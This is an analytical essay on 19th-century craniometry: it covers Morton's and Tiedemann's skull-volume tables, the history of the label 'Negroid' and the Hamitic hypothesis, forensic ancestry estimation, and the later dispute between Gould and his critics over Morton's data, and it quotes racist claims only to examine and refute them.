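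His table does not support the estimate. Hindus, Egyptians and Fellahs make up 104 of the 171 Caucasian skulls, ancient and modern, or 61%. If Hottentots and Australians made up 61% of the Negro group, its average would indeed be 78. But the Caucasian average, which already includes its own 61%, is 83, so the gap would be about five cubic inches. With the skulls he had, the averages are 83.4 and 81.8, a gap of less than two. The Negro average could fall to 75 only if the group contained only Hottentots and Australians. Because the family means are rounded to whole numbers, each of these results could be off by up to half a cubic inch, which is too little to explain a gap of nine.

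The averages also depend on the choice of categories. Tiedemann counted Australians as Malays. Doing the same with Morton's eight Australians would lower Morton's Malay average from 85.6 to 82.9.

Sex had a larger effect than most of these choices. The three Hottentot skulls in the *Catalogue* all belonged to women. The five skulls in the English row all belonged to men: three executed criminals, a man listed as a lunatic, and the doubtful soldier. One of the criminals came from Scotland or the north of Ireland, according to the letter that came with his skull. The gap of 21 cubic inches between the English and the Hottentots therefore compares men with women. Among the eight Australians, the five males average 78 cubic inches and the three females 70, a difference nearly as large as the nine cubic inches Morton reported between Teutons and Africans. He had recorded the sex of most skulls,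 so he could have separated men from women in the table.

### Tiedemann's millet seed

In *On the Brain of the Negro*, Tiedemann tested a claim by several well-known naturalists, among them Camper and the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, that Africans had smaller brains than Europeans and stood closer to apes. He wrote that if the claim were true, Africans would deserve a different place in society from the one Britain had recently given them by abolishing slavery. He compared brain weights and dissected brains, then turned to skulls because he had few African brains to examine.

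Tiedemann weighed each skull empty, filled it with dry millet seed through the hole at the base, weighed it again and subtracted. His results are therefore weights of millet in ounces, not volumes. He used skulls from museums and private collections in Britain, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands, and included only those "of whose authenticity" he was convinced. He listed where each skull was held so that others could check it, but he accepted the collections' labels without explaining how he judged them authentic.

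He published no average for any race. Mitchell calculated them from his lists of 248 skulls:

| Tiedemann's group | Skulls | Mean (ounces of millet) | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 117 | 39.59 | 27.81–57.49 |
| American | 27 | 39.15 | 31.84–59.00 |
| Malay | 43 | 38.56 | 19.35–49.22 |
| Mongolian | 20 | 38.41 | 25.04–49.17 |
| Ethiopian | 41 | 37.17 | 24.96–54.32 |

Caucasians come first and Africans last, as in *Crania Americana*, though the groups in between fall in a different order. Tiedemann looked at the same lists and wrote that the African braincase "in general, is not smaller" than that of other races. Mitchell attributes this conclusion to the wide overlap in Tiedemann's figures. The African and Caucasian ranges are largely the same, and the 2.4-ounce difference between their averages is about a twelfth of the difference between the smallest and largest African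 skulls. Tiedemann concluded that "neither anatomy nor physiology can justify our placing them beneath the Europeans" in morals or intellect.

Tiedemann's ranges do not show that the groups were equal on average. A range depends only on the smallest and largest skulls and tends to widen as a collection grows, so two large groups can overlap almost completely and still have different averages. The upper end of the African range, 54.32 ounces, comes from one man who died in Sierra Leone, and the next largest African skull held less than 44 ounces. Tiedemann used averages elsewhere, reporting that women's brains weighed on average four to eight ounces less than men's. According to Mitchell, neither Tiedemann nor Morton justified his choice of statistic.

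The averages were not a firm basis for a ranking either. In Tiedemann's enlarged 1837 study of 489 skulls, the African average rose to 37.59 ounces, the Malay average fell to 37.53, and Malays now came last. Because the order changed when he added skulls, it reflected his collection as much as any difference between the races.

Tiedemann had a better argument against the naturalists he was answering, who had relied on Camper's facial angle and a few skulls from the African coast. The English surgeon William Lawrence had illustrated his case with a skull he chose, by his own account, because it was "strongly characterized". Tiedemann replied that he had seen hundreds of African skulls and none of so bad a form. He also cited travellers who described great variety among the peoples of the interior.

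### From seed to intelligence

Both men relied on a chain of proxies. They used seed or shot to measure the volume of the braincase, that volume to represent brain size, brain size to represent intelligence, and a group's average to represent its members.

The volume measurements were sound once Morton switched to shot. Using skull volume to estimate brain size was also reasonable. The braincase also holds membranes and fluid, and Tiedemann suspected that brains shrink in old age, but neither is likely to matter much when comparing averages of large groups of adults.

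Tiedemann assumed as firmly as Combe did that brain size was linked to intelligence, writing that there was "undoubtedly a very close connexion" between the two. His evidence came from extremes. Cuvier's brain had weighed 4 pounds 11 ounces, by the apothecaries' pound of twelve ounces, while that of a man with a severe intellectual disability weighed 1 pound 8 ounces. Such cases show that something has gone badly wrong when a brain is very small, but not that a slightly larger brain means a better mind among healthy adults. Tiedemann's own list included the skull of a Dutchman he described as "talented", which held a little less than the Caucasian average.

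This shared assumption made Tiedemann's case for equality vulnerable. Because he agreed that size indicated intellect, he had to deny any difference in size, and a critic could calculate averages from his lists and use them against him. He could have relied instead on his observation that women's brains were lighter than men's but mostly larger in proportion to their bodies. If body size matters, a raw difference in volume between two groups does not show which has the more capable brain. Morton's table does not adjust for body size.

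Morton's results also contradicted the assumption that skull volume measured intellect. Under his table in 1849, he noted that the "barbarous" tribes of America had much larger brains than the "demi-civilized" Peruvians and Mexicans, that the ancient Egyptians had smaller brains than any Caucasian nation except the Hindus, and that Africans had larger brains than the ancient Egyptians. By that assumption, the Egyptians, whose country he called the cradle of the arts and sciences, should have ranked near the bottom in intellect. Morton did not draw that conclusion. In a footnote to the same paper, he ranked the "Toltecan" nations of Mexico and Peru highest among American peoples, despite his own measurements, and the people of Tierra del Fuego lowest, although he had never owned one of their skulls.

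Individual entries in the *Catalogue* also count against the theory. The skull of Vicente Rivaz, a leader of the Otomi people of Mexico who was "remarkable for his literary attainments", measured 72 cubic inches, while that of Pierce, a convict in Australia who killed and ate his fellow escapees, measured 99.

The last step, judging individuals by their group's average, fails even if the averages are exact and skull size does indicate intellect. Eleven of Tiedemann's 41 African skulls held more than the Caucasian average. In Morton's table, the largest native African skull, at 99 cubic inches, is above the average of every family listed, and the smallest German skull, at 70, is below every average. The overlap in Tiedemann's ranges is good evidence that nobody could infer a person's brain size from a skull's racial label, though it is poor evidence that the group averages were equal.

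## The word Negroid and the people it left out, from 1844

Morton introduced the word "Negroid" for Egyptian skulls in which he saw a mixture of African and European features. Forty years later, British anthropologists used it for one of their three races of humanity. Over the same period, scholars moved Egyptians, Nubians and Ethiopians into the Caucasian race, so the word came to exclude the people of most of the region Morton's skulls came from.

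### Eight heads from Egypt

George Gliddon, a former US consul in Cairo, sent Morton 137 skulls from Egypt and Nubia, and Morton counted 100 of them as ancient Egyptian. In *Crania Ægyptiaca* (1844), Morton used these 100 to decide which race the ancient Egyptians belonged to. He recognised only Caucasians and Negroes among them, apart from a few mixed heads in which African features predominated. He proposed the name "Negroid" for these mixed heads. He described their bones as more or less African in form but their hair as "long but sometimes harsh", and compared them with people of mixed African and European descent in his own day.

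Morton classed eight heads as Negroid: a child's from Memphis, two women's from a cave at Maabdeh and five from Thebes. The six whose volume could be measured held 71, 77, 77, 77, 87 and 88 cubic inches. Their average is 79.5, which he gave as 80 in his text and 79 in his table. The skulls he classed as "Egyptian", and so as Caucasian, also averaged 80. Volume did not separate the two groups, and the distinction depended on how he judged faces and hair.

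Morton gave hair great weight. He thought two of the five heads from Thebes might have passed for "genuine Negroes" if their hair had been less fine. Yet only four of the eight Negroid heads still had hair to examine. He found one "unmixed" African in the whole collection, an old woman with short woolly hair, from a burial mound near the island of Philae.

Morton classed five more heads as mixed because they seemed mainly Caucasian with a trace of something else. He described one, No. 839, as "Egyptian blended with the Negro form?", and another, No. 888, reminded him of modern Nubians. In his 1849 *Catalogue* he called both skulls "Ancient Nubian", a term he said he used "without any reference to the Negro race". He also wrote there of "the ancient Caucasians of Ethiopia". The two skulls had in effect changed race within five years. The *Catalogue* lists eleven "Negroid Egyptian" skulls under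 "Mixed Races".

Morton concluded that more than eight-tenths of the hundred Egyptians were pure Caucasians. Sommer (2024), in *Kinship Denied and Acknowledged*, explains that this mattered so much to him because he reasoned that if the races of his day already existed in ancient Egypt, with Africans as slaves, they must be very old and perhaps had never shared an ancestor. After Morton's death in 1851, Gliddon and Josiah Nott, a surgeon and plantation owner in Alabama, used the book to argue for separate origins and to defend a racial hierarchy.

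Morton presented the word *Negroid* as his own in a paper he read in Philadelphia between December 1842 and April 1843. Dictionary.com dates its first recorded use to 1855–60, more than a decade too late. His sense of the word was still in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary in 1913, which defines the noun as a member of certain East African tribes who show "an admixture with other races", although it defines the adjective as characteristic of or resembling "the negro".

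### From a mixture to a race

The English anatomist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the word a much wider meaning. In *On the Methods and Results of Ethnology* (1865), he counted eleven "persistent modifications" of mankind, avoiding the word "race" because he thought it prejudged how the groups had arisen. Four of the eleven were dark-skinned peoples with woolly or tufted hair: the Negroes of Africa, the Bushmen, the "Negritos" of Tasmania and the western Pacific, and the Andaman Islanders. He left out the Abyssinians, as Europeans then called the people of highland Ethiopia, because he considered them a mixture of stocks.

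Five years later Huxley, in *On the Geographical Distribution of the Chief Modifications of Mankind*, reduced the eleven to four main types, which he called Australioid, Negroid, Xanthochroic (fair whites) and Mongoloid. He added the "dark whites" of southern Europe and western Asia, but suspected they were a cross between fair whites and Australioids. The Negroid type now included all four of the groups he had listed separately in 1865. "Theories of Race", in *Thomas Henry Huxley*, remarks that he never settled how many races there were.

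Hair was again the deciding feature. Huxley described the Egyptians as having dark skin, long skulls, fleshy lips and broad noses, which he also listed as Negroid features. But their hair was silky and wavy, so he placed them closest to the Australians. He did the same with the darker people of southern Arabia. His Negroid type therefore included Tasmanians along with West Africans but left out Egyptians. The biologist Alan Templeton pointed out in 2016 that Africans are more closely related to Europeans than to the dark-skinned peoples of Melanesia.

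Huxley's audience disagreed about where the boundaries lay. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace wanted to class the Tahitians as Negroid. He thought they resembled the Papuans in everything but colour, and he cited their "vivacity, demonstrativeness, and laughter". Huxley had put them with the Mongoloids, and Blumenbach had used a Tahitian skull to represent his Malay variety. Luke Burke, also in the audience, thought differences in skin, hair and skull proportions were too trivial to define the main divisions of mankind.

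William Henry Flower, director of the Natural History Museum in London, reduced the number of types to three. His January 1885 address, *The Varieties of the Human Species*, listed the "Ethiopian, Negroid, or Melanian" type alongside the Mongolian and the Caucasian. "Ethiopian" was Blumenbach's term and "Negroid" was Morton's.

| Author | Main groups | Whom the African label covered | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
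| Morton, 1844 | Two, among Egyptian skulls only | "Negroid": eight mixed heads | Projecting face, African bone structure, long and sometimes harsh hair |
| Huxley, 1865 | Eleven | "Negro": Africans south of the Sahara, without the Bushmen | Dark skin, woolly hair, long skull, projecting jaws, thick lips |
| Huxley, 1870 | Four, and a probable mixture | "Negroid": the same, with the Bushmen and the Negritos | Brown to black skin, short crisp or woolly hair, little beard, long skull, flat broad nose, projecting jaws and lips |
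| Flower, 1885 | Three | "Ethiopian, Negroid, or Melanian": Africans, Bushmen, Melanesians, Negritos | Dark to nearly black skin, frizzly hair, long skull, flat broad nose, projecting jaws, thick lips, large teeth |

Writers often drew conclusions about intelligence from lists like these. In an 1865 essay supporting emancipation, reprinted in Theories of Race, Huxley wrote that no rational man who knew the facts thought the average African equal to the average white man. He expected Africans to lose any contest of thought against a "bigger-brained and smaller-jawed rival". The *Encyclopædia Britannica* of 1910–11 also listed physical traits and then stated mental inferiority as fact.

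### How the Hamites became white

The type in these lists looks uniform partly because scholars removed the Africans who did not fit it and classed them as "Hamites", a supposed branch of the Caucasian race named after Ham, a son of Noah. In *The Hamitic Hypothesis* (1969), the historian Edith Sanders traces how a name once used for Black Africans came to be used for people classed as Caucasian.

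In Genesis, Noah curses Canaan, Ham's son. Later tradition added that the curse had turned Ham's descendants black, and Europeans used this to justify enslaving Africans. After Napoleon invaded Egypt in 1798, his scholars encountered monuments older than those of Greece, and one of them, Vivant Denon, described the Egyptians as having broad, flat noses and thick lips. Anyone who thought Africans incapable of civilisation now had to explain Egypt. Theologians pointed out that Noah had cursed only Canaan and not Ham's other sons, who included Mizraim, the ancestor of the Egyptians. They could therefore count the Egyptians as both Hamites and Caucasians. Sanders sees Morton's Egyptian skulls as scientific support for the same revision.

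Explorers and anthropologists then reported Hamites further south. John Hanning Speke, who reached the kingdom of Buganda in present-day Uganda in 1862, credited its elaborate government to cattle-herding conquerors related to the Oromo of Ethiopia. The Italian anthropologist Giuseppe Sergi identified Hamites chiefly by their language, but included the Masai and the Tutsi, who he said had wholly or partly lost it. By the late 1880s, the German encyclopaedia *Meyers Konversations-Lexikon* classified Aboriginal Australians as Negroid and the Hamites of northern Africa as Caucasoid.

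The British anthropologist Charles Gabriel Seligman published the best-known version of the hypothesis in *Races of Africa* in 1930. The book has one chapter on "the true Negro", by which he meant West Africans, and another on the Hamites. Seligman wrote that "the civilizations of Africa are the civilizations of the Hamites". He described them as "pastoral 'Europeans'" who were quicker-witted than the farmers they conquered. Sanders found the same claim in the editions of 1957 and 1966.

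The procedure made the type almost impossible to refute. An author began with a "true Negro" who had the features least like a European's. He attributed narrower noses or looser hair in other Africans to Caucasian ancestry and reclassified those people as Hamites. The remaining Africans then fitted the description better. Authors could also infer Caucasian ancestry from a well-run kingdom, as they did in Buganda. Morton's sorting of skulls is a small-scale example. He saw possible African features in 14 of the 100 skulls, but he classed eight as Negroid and five as mixed, which left only one to represent the Negro race.

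People had moved between north-east Africa and Arabia for thousands of years, and many populations there have ancestors from both sides of the Red Sea. This does not show that the features of West Africans are the original African ones, or that immigrants founded the kingdoms. Some evidence directly contradicted the hypothesis. The archaeologist Gertrude Caton-Thompson excavated the stone ruins of Great Zimbabwe in 1929 and concluded that Africans had built them. In the 1950s the linguist Joseph Greenberg argued that the "Hamitic" languages did not form a single branch separate from the Semitic ones, which removed the main support for Sergi's classification.

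The idea also had practical consequences. Belgian officials in Rwanda regarded the Tutsi as Hamites who were born to rule, and in the 1930s they issued identity papers that fixed each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. In 1974 the British biologist John Baker was still describing an "Ethiopid" type, whose members he said had an "essentially Caucasoid" facial form and invariably brown skin.

### Firmin, Du Bois, Cobb and Boas

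Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer and a member of the Anthropological Society of Paris, published *The Equality of the Human Races* in 1885, the year of Flower's address. He used the anthropologists' own tables of skull volume and head shape to show that the ranking of the races changed with the measurement. An anthropologist could get a particular ranking by choosing the measurement. Firmin also argued that the ancient Egyptians had been black Africans. His book had little influence on European anthropology at the time.

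In *The Negro* (1915), the American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois attacked the definition itself. He wrote that scientists looking for the "typical Negro" had ruled out one part of Africa after another until only a small country between the Senegal and Niger rivers was left, and that even there they found signs of many stocks. He estimated that at least nine-tenths of Africans did not match the type, and objected that nobody defined white people so narrowly, since a "white" man could have any build or shape of skull.

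Du Bois also noticed that the rule for mixed ancestry varied by place. American usage counted a person of African and European descent as a Negro. In Africa, scientists used the same kind of mixture to transfer "millions of Negroids" to the white race. Either rule might be defensible alone, but together they assigned people of similar descent to different races.

Du Bois's account is weaker where he reclaims peoples for the Negro race. He described early Babylonian culture as Negroid and found the type among Jews, Syrians and Assyrians, relying largely on statues and hair. He widened the category as freely as the Hamitic writers had narrowed it. His better argument was that the groups "fade into each other so insensibly" that no scientific definition of race is possible, which is close to what Blumenbach had said of his own varieties.

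After Jesse Owens won four gold medals at the 1936 Olympics, commentators credited the speed of Black sprinters to a "Negroid" calf, foot and heel bone. The anthropologist W. Montague Cobb examined Owens and found that he did not have them. Cobb wrote that the leading Black athletes shared "not a single physical characteristic, including skin color", that would classify them as Negroes.

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, tested whether head shape was permanent, as the idea of fixed types required. He measured nearly 18,000 European immigrants and their children in New York, using the cephalic index, the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length. In *Changes in Bodily Form of Descendants of Immigrants* (1912), he reported that children born in the United States differed from those born in Europe. The American-born children of round-headed East European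 Jews had longer heads, while those of long-headed Sicilians had rounder heads.

Boas answered his critics by publishing his raw measurements in 1928, and two teams later reanalysed them. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz, in *A Reassessment of Human Cranial Plasticity* (2002), found that the differences between American-born and European-born children were very small and statistically insignificant. Clarence Gravlee, Russell Bernard and William Leonard, in *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (2003), concluded that Boas had been largely right. The two teams disagree less than this suggests. Differences between ethnic groups in the data are much larger than any effect of birthplace, so head shape largely follows descent. Gravlee and his colleagues make a good case that birthplace also had some effect, which is evidence against a head shape that never changes. However, Boas measured only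 Europeans, so his study can help show whether types in general are permanent, but not whether an African type existed.

### The type after 1945

*The Race Question*, a statement UNESCO published in 1950, blamed the doctrine of racial inequality for helping to cause the Second World War and proposed replacing "race" with "ethnic groups". But it also recorded that anthropologists agreed on three major divisions of mankind, Mongoloid, Negroid and Caucasoid. Physical anthropologists and geneticists complained that sociologists had dominated the drafting, and UNESCO issued a second statement in 1951. The second statement kept "race" as a term for classifying physical differences, but said there was no basis for believing that groups differed in their innate capacity for intellectual development.

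Carleton Coon, an American anthropologist, still defended deep racial divisions in *The Origin of Races* (1962). He divided humans into Caucasoids, Mongoloids, Australoids and two races of Africans south of the Sahara, "Capoids" in the south and "Congoids" elsewhere. He claimed that five populations of *Homo erectus* had each evolved separately into *Homo sapiens*, and that the Caucasoids had done so about 200,000 years before the Congoids. Ashley Montagu, a British-American anthropologist, replied that one species turns into another too gradually for this to be plausible. Segregationists in the American South cited the book. Coon publicly took no side, but privately helped his cousin Carleton Putnam, a prominent segregationist, sharpen his arguments.

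In 2019, the professional body of US biological anthropologists wrote that race "was never accurate in the past, and it remains inaccurate" as a description of human biological variation. The American Heritage Dictionary marks *Negroid* "No longer in scientific use", but the word was still among the labels of ImageNet, a large image collection begun in the 2000s.

### Reading race from a skull

Forensic anthropologists kept the three types longer than most other anthropologists. Police in the United States compare unidentified skeletons with missing-person reports, which usually give a race, so they ask the examiner to predict the race a report would list. Around 2000, forensic writers still described a "Negroid" skull by its wide nasal opening, rectangular palate, projecting jaws and large teeth. Many later replaced the three names with African, Asian and European "ancestry" but kept similar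 lists of traits.

In a 1992 article, Norman Sauer considered why, if races do not exist, forensic anthropologists are "so good at identifying them". He answered that an examiner who gets it right has predicted how other people classified the person in life. Skull shape can be a fair guide to that classification where a country's population descends mainly from a few distant regions, even if those regions do not correspond to natural types. In a country with a different history of migration, the same skull might suggest another category or none.

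The trait lists did badly when researchers checked them. In *Cranial Nonmetric Variation and Estimating Ancestry* (2009), Joseph Hefner recorded eleven commonly used traits in skulls from several populations and found far more variation within each group than the lists assumed. He recommended statistical models that combine the traits and report error rates. Fordisc, a program that Jantz and Stephen Ousley released in the 1990s, already did something similar with measurements. It compares a skull with reference groups and calculates which group it most resembles.

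Reformers disagree about whether better statistics are enough. Elizabeth DiGangi and Jonathan Bethard, in *Uncloaking a Lost Cause* (2021), want examiners to stop estimating ancestry. They argue that the practice reinforces belief in biological races, and that nobody has shown it helps to identify the dead. It might even delay an identification if investigators give less effort to victims from some groups. Ann Ross and Marin Pilloud, also writing in 2021, want examiners to estimate "population affinity" instead of ancestry, meaning how closely a skeleton resembles particular populations, taking into account the history of migration and local ancestry.

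Ross and Pilloud's proposal suits regions where three continental categories explain little, such as Latin America, but it still depends on the reference skeletons. Several of the large American collections consist of unclaimed bodies from early twentieth-century morgues and hospitals, and their race labels come from the paperwork that arrived with them.

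## Morton's skulls are measured again, 1978 to 2018

Few scientists still discussed Morton's averages in 1978, when Stephen Jay Gould argued in the journal *Science* that Morton had unconsciously adjusted them to fit his beliefs about race. Gould repeated the charge in his bestseller *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), and university teachers still assign his account of Morton. Later researchers remeasured the skulls, checked Gould's arithmetic and found some of Morton's unpublished notes. They largely agree that Morton's lead-shot measurements were accurate, but have disagreed about his earlier measurements with seed and about whether averages from such a collection mean anything.

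### Gould's argument from seed and shot

Gould did not measure any skulls. He compared the averages Morton published in 1839, measured with pepper seed, with the later ones measured with lead shot. Pressing harder fits more seed into a skull but makes much less difference with shot. Gould accepted Morton's claim that shot gave repeatable results and treated the shot figures as correct.

Gould then considered what kind of error could explain the difference between the seed and shot measurements. Careless work with seed would make some skulls measure too large and others too small, which widens the spread but need not change a group's average. Seed that always packed too loosely would lower every group's average by a similar amount. If one race's average rose much more than the others' when Morton switched to shot, the error must have depended on race. Gould calculated that the average rose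 by 5.4 cubic inches for Africans, 2.2 for Native Americans and 1.8 for Caucasians.

Gould suspected that Morton had underfilled African skulls in 1839. He imagined Morton filling a large African skull lightly and giving it "a few desultory shakes", then pushing hard with his thumb to fit more seed into a small Caucasian one. He called this only a plausible scenario, but later writers often cited it as something he had demonstrated, as Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues point out in *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011). Gould did not accuse Morton of fraud, and he praised him for publishing the raw data that made the criticism possible.

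### The skulls Gould could not match

The American figure is sound, because Morton published both a seed and a shot reading for 111 American skulls. For the other races he published only the average, largest and smallest seed readings. Gould therefore used the order in which skulls entered the collection to work out which ones Morton had measured in 1839. According to Mitchell, Gould could identify only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of 49 Caucasian ones (Morton's printed table has 52). Morton had borrowed many of the others and never measured them with shot.

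Gould was therefore comparing a seed average for 29 African skulls with a shot average for 18 of them, and the missing eleven could account for the whole gap. The 1839 average for Africans was 78 cubic inches, so a rise of 5.4 puts the shot average of the eighteen at 83.4. Suppose that seed understated African skulls by 2.2 cubic inches, as it did American ones. The eighteen would have averaged 81.2 with seed, and the other eleven would have averaged:

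(29 × 78 − 18 × 81.2) ÷ 11 ≈ 73 cubic inches

That is about 75 cubic inches when measured with shot. Gould thought it far-fetched that the missing skulls were so small, and it would be if all 29 came from one population. But Morton's 1849 table includes two families in the Negro group, the Hottentots and the Australians, that average exactly 75. Eleven skulls from peoples like these would account for the gap without any measurement bias.

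Gould could not have avoided the problem by comparing the whole African groups of 1839 and 1849, because about fifty of the "Native African" skulls reached Morton only in 1840, according to Renschler and Monge in *The Samuel George Morton Cranial Collection*.

### Subgroups and recalculated averages

Gould also accused Morton of including or leaving out large subgroups to get the averages he expected. Peruvians, who had small skulls, made up 23% of the American sample in 1839 and nearly half of it in 1849, and Gould blamed them for the low American average. Lewis and colleagues replied that Morton had calculated the 1849 figure by averaging the means of three families: Peruvians, Mexicans and "barbarous tribes". The number of Peruvian skulls therefore did not affect it. The American average also changed little between 1839 and 1849. Lewis and colleagues put the fall at 0.3 cubic inches, although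 another figure they give for 1839 would make it 0.9.

This refutes the claim that Morton lowered the average by adding Peruvians, but it does not answer Gould's complaint that he treated the races unevenly. Morton averaged three families, which gave Peruvians and Mexicans two-thirds of the weight. He printed that average but withheld a Caucasian one because he considered it unbalanced. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) consider Gould's complaint reasonable in *Gould on Morton, Redux*.

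Gould also wrongly claimed that Morton never calculated averages for individual American nations, and so hid the fact that four Iroquois skulls averaged 91.5 cubic inches. Lewis and colleagues found at least twelve such averages in *Crania Americana*, where Morton remarked that the Iroquois came "within two inches of the Caucasian mean". Gould thought Morton had failed to notice the misprinted American average of 82 because it suited him. But other scholars had described corrected copies, and Lewis and colleagues found another in Gould's own papers at Stanford, with the 82 changed to 80 in old ink.

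Gould's recalculated averages ran from 83 to 86 cubic inches, and he concluded that there were "no differences to speak of" among the races. Several of his choices helped produce this result. For the seed figures, he averaged the means of the American nations but left out any nation with fewer than four skulls. He dropped 34 of 144 skulls, including six small ones that his own rule should have kept. For the shot figures, he counted only American skulls that Morton had also measured with seed, but did not restrict the other races this way. Without that restriction, his American average falls from 86 to about 83. His Caucasian average of 85 should have been 87. In a footnote to *The Mismeasure of Man*, he admitted misreading a smudged 89 as 80, according to Discover's *The Mismeasure of Stephen Jay Gould*.

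Gould's errors mostly made the races look more alike, which was the result he wanted. Lewis and colleagues conclude that his analysis is probably a better example of bias than Morton's.

### Filling the skulls again

John S. Michael, who began the work as an undergraduate, remeasured a random sample of the collection and reported in 1988 that the volumes Morton had measured with shot were generally accurate. Jason Lewis and colleagues thought Michael's study too flawed to be informative. Their own project began as a class exercise on skull shape and climate at the University of Pennsylvania, where Lewis was in his first year. They eventually remeasured 308 (46%) of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published.

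Seven of Morton's readings, about 2%, differed significantly from the new measurements, each by more than 5.5%. If Morton had favoured white people, he should have mostly overestimated skulls he classed as white and underestimated the rest. Only the Egyptian group had more errors than chance would predict. He overestimated three of its 13 skulls, which he regarded as African. His three largest overestimates were for an Egyptian Copt he classed as "Negro" (12%), a Seminole (8%) and a native African (7%).

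Newspapers reported that Lewis and colleagues had refuted Gould. Weisberg and Paul (2016) replied in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* that the new measurements could not refute him, because he had always accepted the shot figures. His charge concerned the seed measurements, and Lewis and colleagues had checked only the shot. *PLOS Biology*, which had published the original study, invited them to respond, but they declined and referred readers to their paper. Kaplan and colleagues, who had made the same objection a year earlier, called the remeasurement "completely pointless". That is too harsh, since Gould's argument depended on the shot figures being right, and he had accepted them without checking. Lewis and colleagues confirmed that premise, which made the gap between the seed and shot figures harder to dismiss.

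Lewis and colleagues separately attributed the gap to mistakes in measuring with seed, because individual American skulls changed by very different amounts between seed and shot, even within one nation. One Peruvian skull gained 12 cubic inches and another lost 5.5. Morton had also blamed an assistant for some of the early errors.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether such mistakes were enough. They drew 18 skulls at random from the American skulls Morton had measured both ways, calculated the average rise, and repeated the draw many times. The average rise exceeded five cubic inches in far fewer than 1% of the draws. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The changes in individual American skulls have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the average change for 18 skulls would typically differ from the true value by about 2.8 ÷ √18, or 0.66. Gould's African figure is 3.2 above the American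 one, nearly five times that amount.

Random error is therefore a poor explanation for Gould's figure of 5.4. But Kaplan and colleagues' test used only skulls with both readings, so it cannot distinguish bias from a change in which skulls Morton measured.

Weisberg and Paul also disputed the lesson Lewis and colleagues drew, that "biased scientists are inevitable, biased results are not". They say this was Gould's own view, because he thought scientists could limit bias by publishing their data and scrutinising one another's work. Gould's wording was less consistent, since in his 1978 article he also called the unconscious massaging of data "rampant, endemic, and unavoidable" in a profession that rewards clear discoveries.

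### Morton's own seed figures

Deciding between bias and a change of skulls required seed readings for individual African and Caucasian skulls. Mitchell found some in Morton's signed copy of his own 1840 catalogue, where Morton had written volumes in ink beside at least 51 entries. Mitchell gives three reasons to think these are seed readings. Morton began using shot only in the spring of 1841. The handwritten volumes differ from the shot volumes he later published for the same skulls. They also include volumes for two skulls from Combe's collection, the Swiss skull and a Lowland Scot's, which appear in *Crania Americana* but never belonged to Morton.

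Forty-two of the 51 skulls have a later measurement made with lead shot and can be assigned to one of Morton's 1839 racial categories. The table combines Mitchell's results with Gould's estimates, all in cubic inches.

| Group | Skulls in the 1839 average | Gould's estimate of the rise | Skulls with both readings | Average rise in those skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 29 | 5.4 | 5 | 1.9 |
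| Caucasian | 52 | 1.8 | 22 | 3.4 |
| American | 147 | 2.2 | 111 | 2.2 |
| Malay | 18 | none | 13 | 4.3 |
| Mongolian | 10 | none | 2 | 2.0 |

In these skulls, the rise in measured capacity was smaller for Africans than for Caucasians, the opposite of what we would expect if Morton had underfilled African skulls and overfilled Caucasian ones. The differences between groups were not statistically significant except for the Malays, whose result depended on a single skull that gained 13 cubic inches.

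Five African skulls are a very small sample, and Morton did not choose them at random. The seed readings for the other 24 are still missing, as are those for 30 of the 52 Caucasian skulls. Some of the missing readings may once have been in the same book, which has red wax stains where paper notes have come loose. Four skulls sent from Liberia have printed entries but no handwritten volume measurements, although Morton used skulls from the same sender in 1839. Mitchell accepts that Gould's charge "may yet stand".

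The five skulls make the charge of bias harder to sustain. If they are among the eighteen that Gould identified, the other thirteen must have risen by an average of 6.7 cubic inches to produce his 5.4, yet none of the five rose by more than 4. Morton would have had to measure these five fairly and underfill most of the others, and whoever helped him fill the skulls, probably his friend Phillips, would have had to share his bias. The explanation based on borrowed skulls is more likely because it needs only a difference between two sets of skulls that are known to differ. Nobody has confirmed it, however, by identifying the eleven missing African skulls.

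### What the averages could show

Kaplan and colleagues think that Gould and his critics were arguing about the wrong thing. Gould looked for a better way to average Morton's skulls and Lewis and colleagues defended the original way, but whether an average is right depends on the question it is meant to answer. Kaplan and colleagues use the example of a genus of trees with one common species and one rare one. Someone who wants the typical height of a tree in the wild should count every tree equally, while someone comparing the species should give each species equal weight.

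To estimate the average skull volume of Native Americans, Morton would have had to decide whether to count people of mixed descent, which skulls were too deformed to include, and whether the population meant the people living in 1839 or those living before European diseases and violence had killed so many. He would also have needed a representative sample, but he mostly had whatever skulls people sent him. Gould's averages of averages had all the same problems.

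Kaplan and colleagues also found that, in Morton's volumes, the variance among individuals was 44 times the variance among races. Because the differences between races were so small relative to the differences within them, a few decisions about which skulls to include can change the ranking. This explains how Morton and Gould could get different rankings from the same measurements.

Asher (2024), in *Could 19th-Century Authors Have Noticed Bergmann's "Rule" in Humans?*, disputes the claim that Morton's collection is useless. Bergmann's rule is the observation that animals tend to be larger in colder regions. Asher grouped 514 of Morton's skulls by the latitude they came from and found that volume increased with distance from the equator in the northern hemisphere, as it does in modern collections. But the correlation is weak, and in Morton's data it is not statistically significant when Asher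 analyses the Americas and the rest of the world separately. The analysis also groups skulls by location rather than by Morton's races, so it gives little support to averages by race.

Asher's other results count against both Morton and Gould. The 37 European and 21 sub-Saharan African skulls that he took from Morton's list do not differ significantly in volume. In a modern dataset of 1,092 European and 631 sub-Saharan African skulls, the European skulls are significantly larger on average. Asher does not try to settle how much of the variation between populations comes from climate, but he thinks Gould had no good reason to insist on equal average volumes. He argues that people's claim to equal treatment does not depend on their having skulls of equal size.

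None of the remeasurements tested the race labels. Lewis and colleagues remeasured the skulls but kept Morton's groups. Asher found that the Egyptian skulls Morton called "Pelasgic" were significantly larger than his other Egyptian skulls, and thinks Morton used size to decide which skulls got that label. Remeasuring the skulls cannot detect this kind of sorting.

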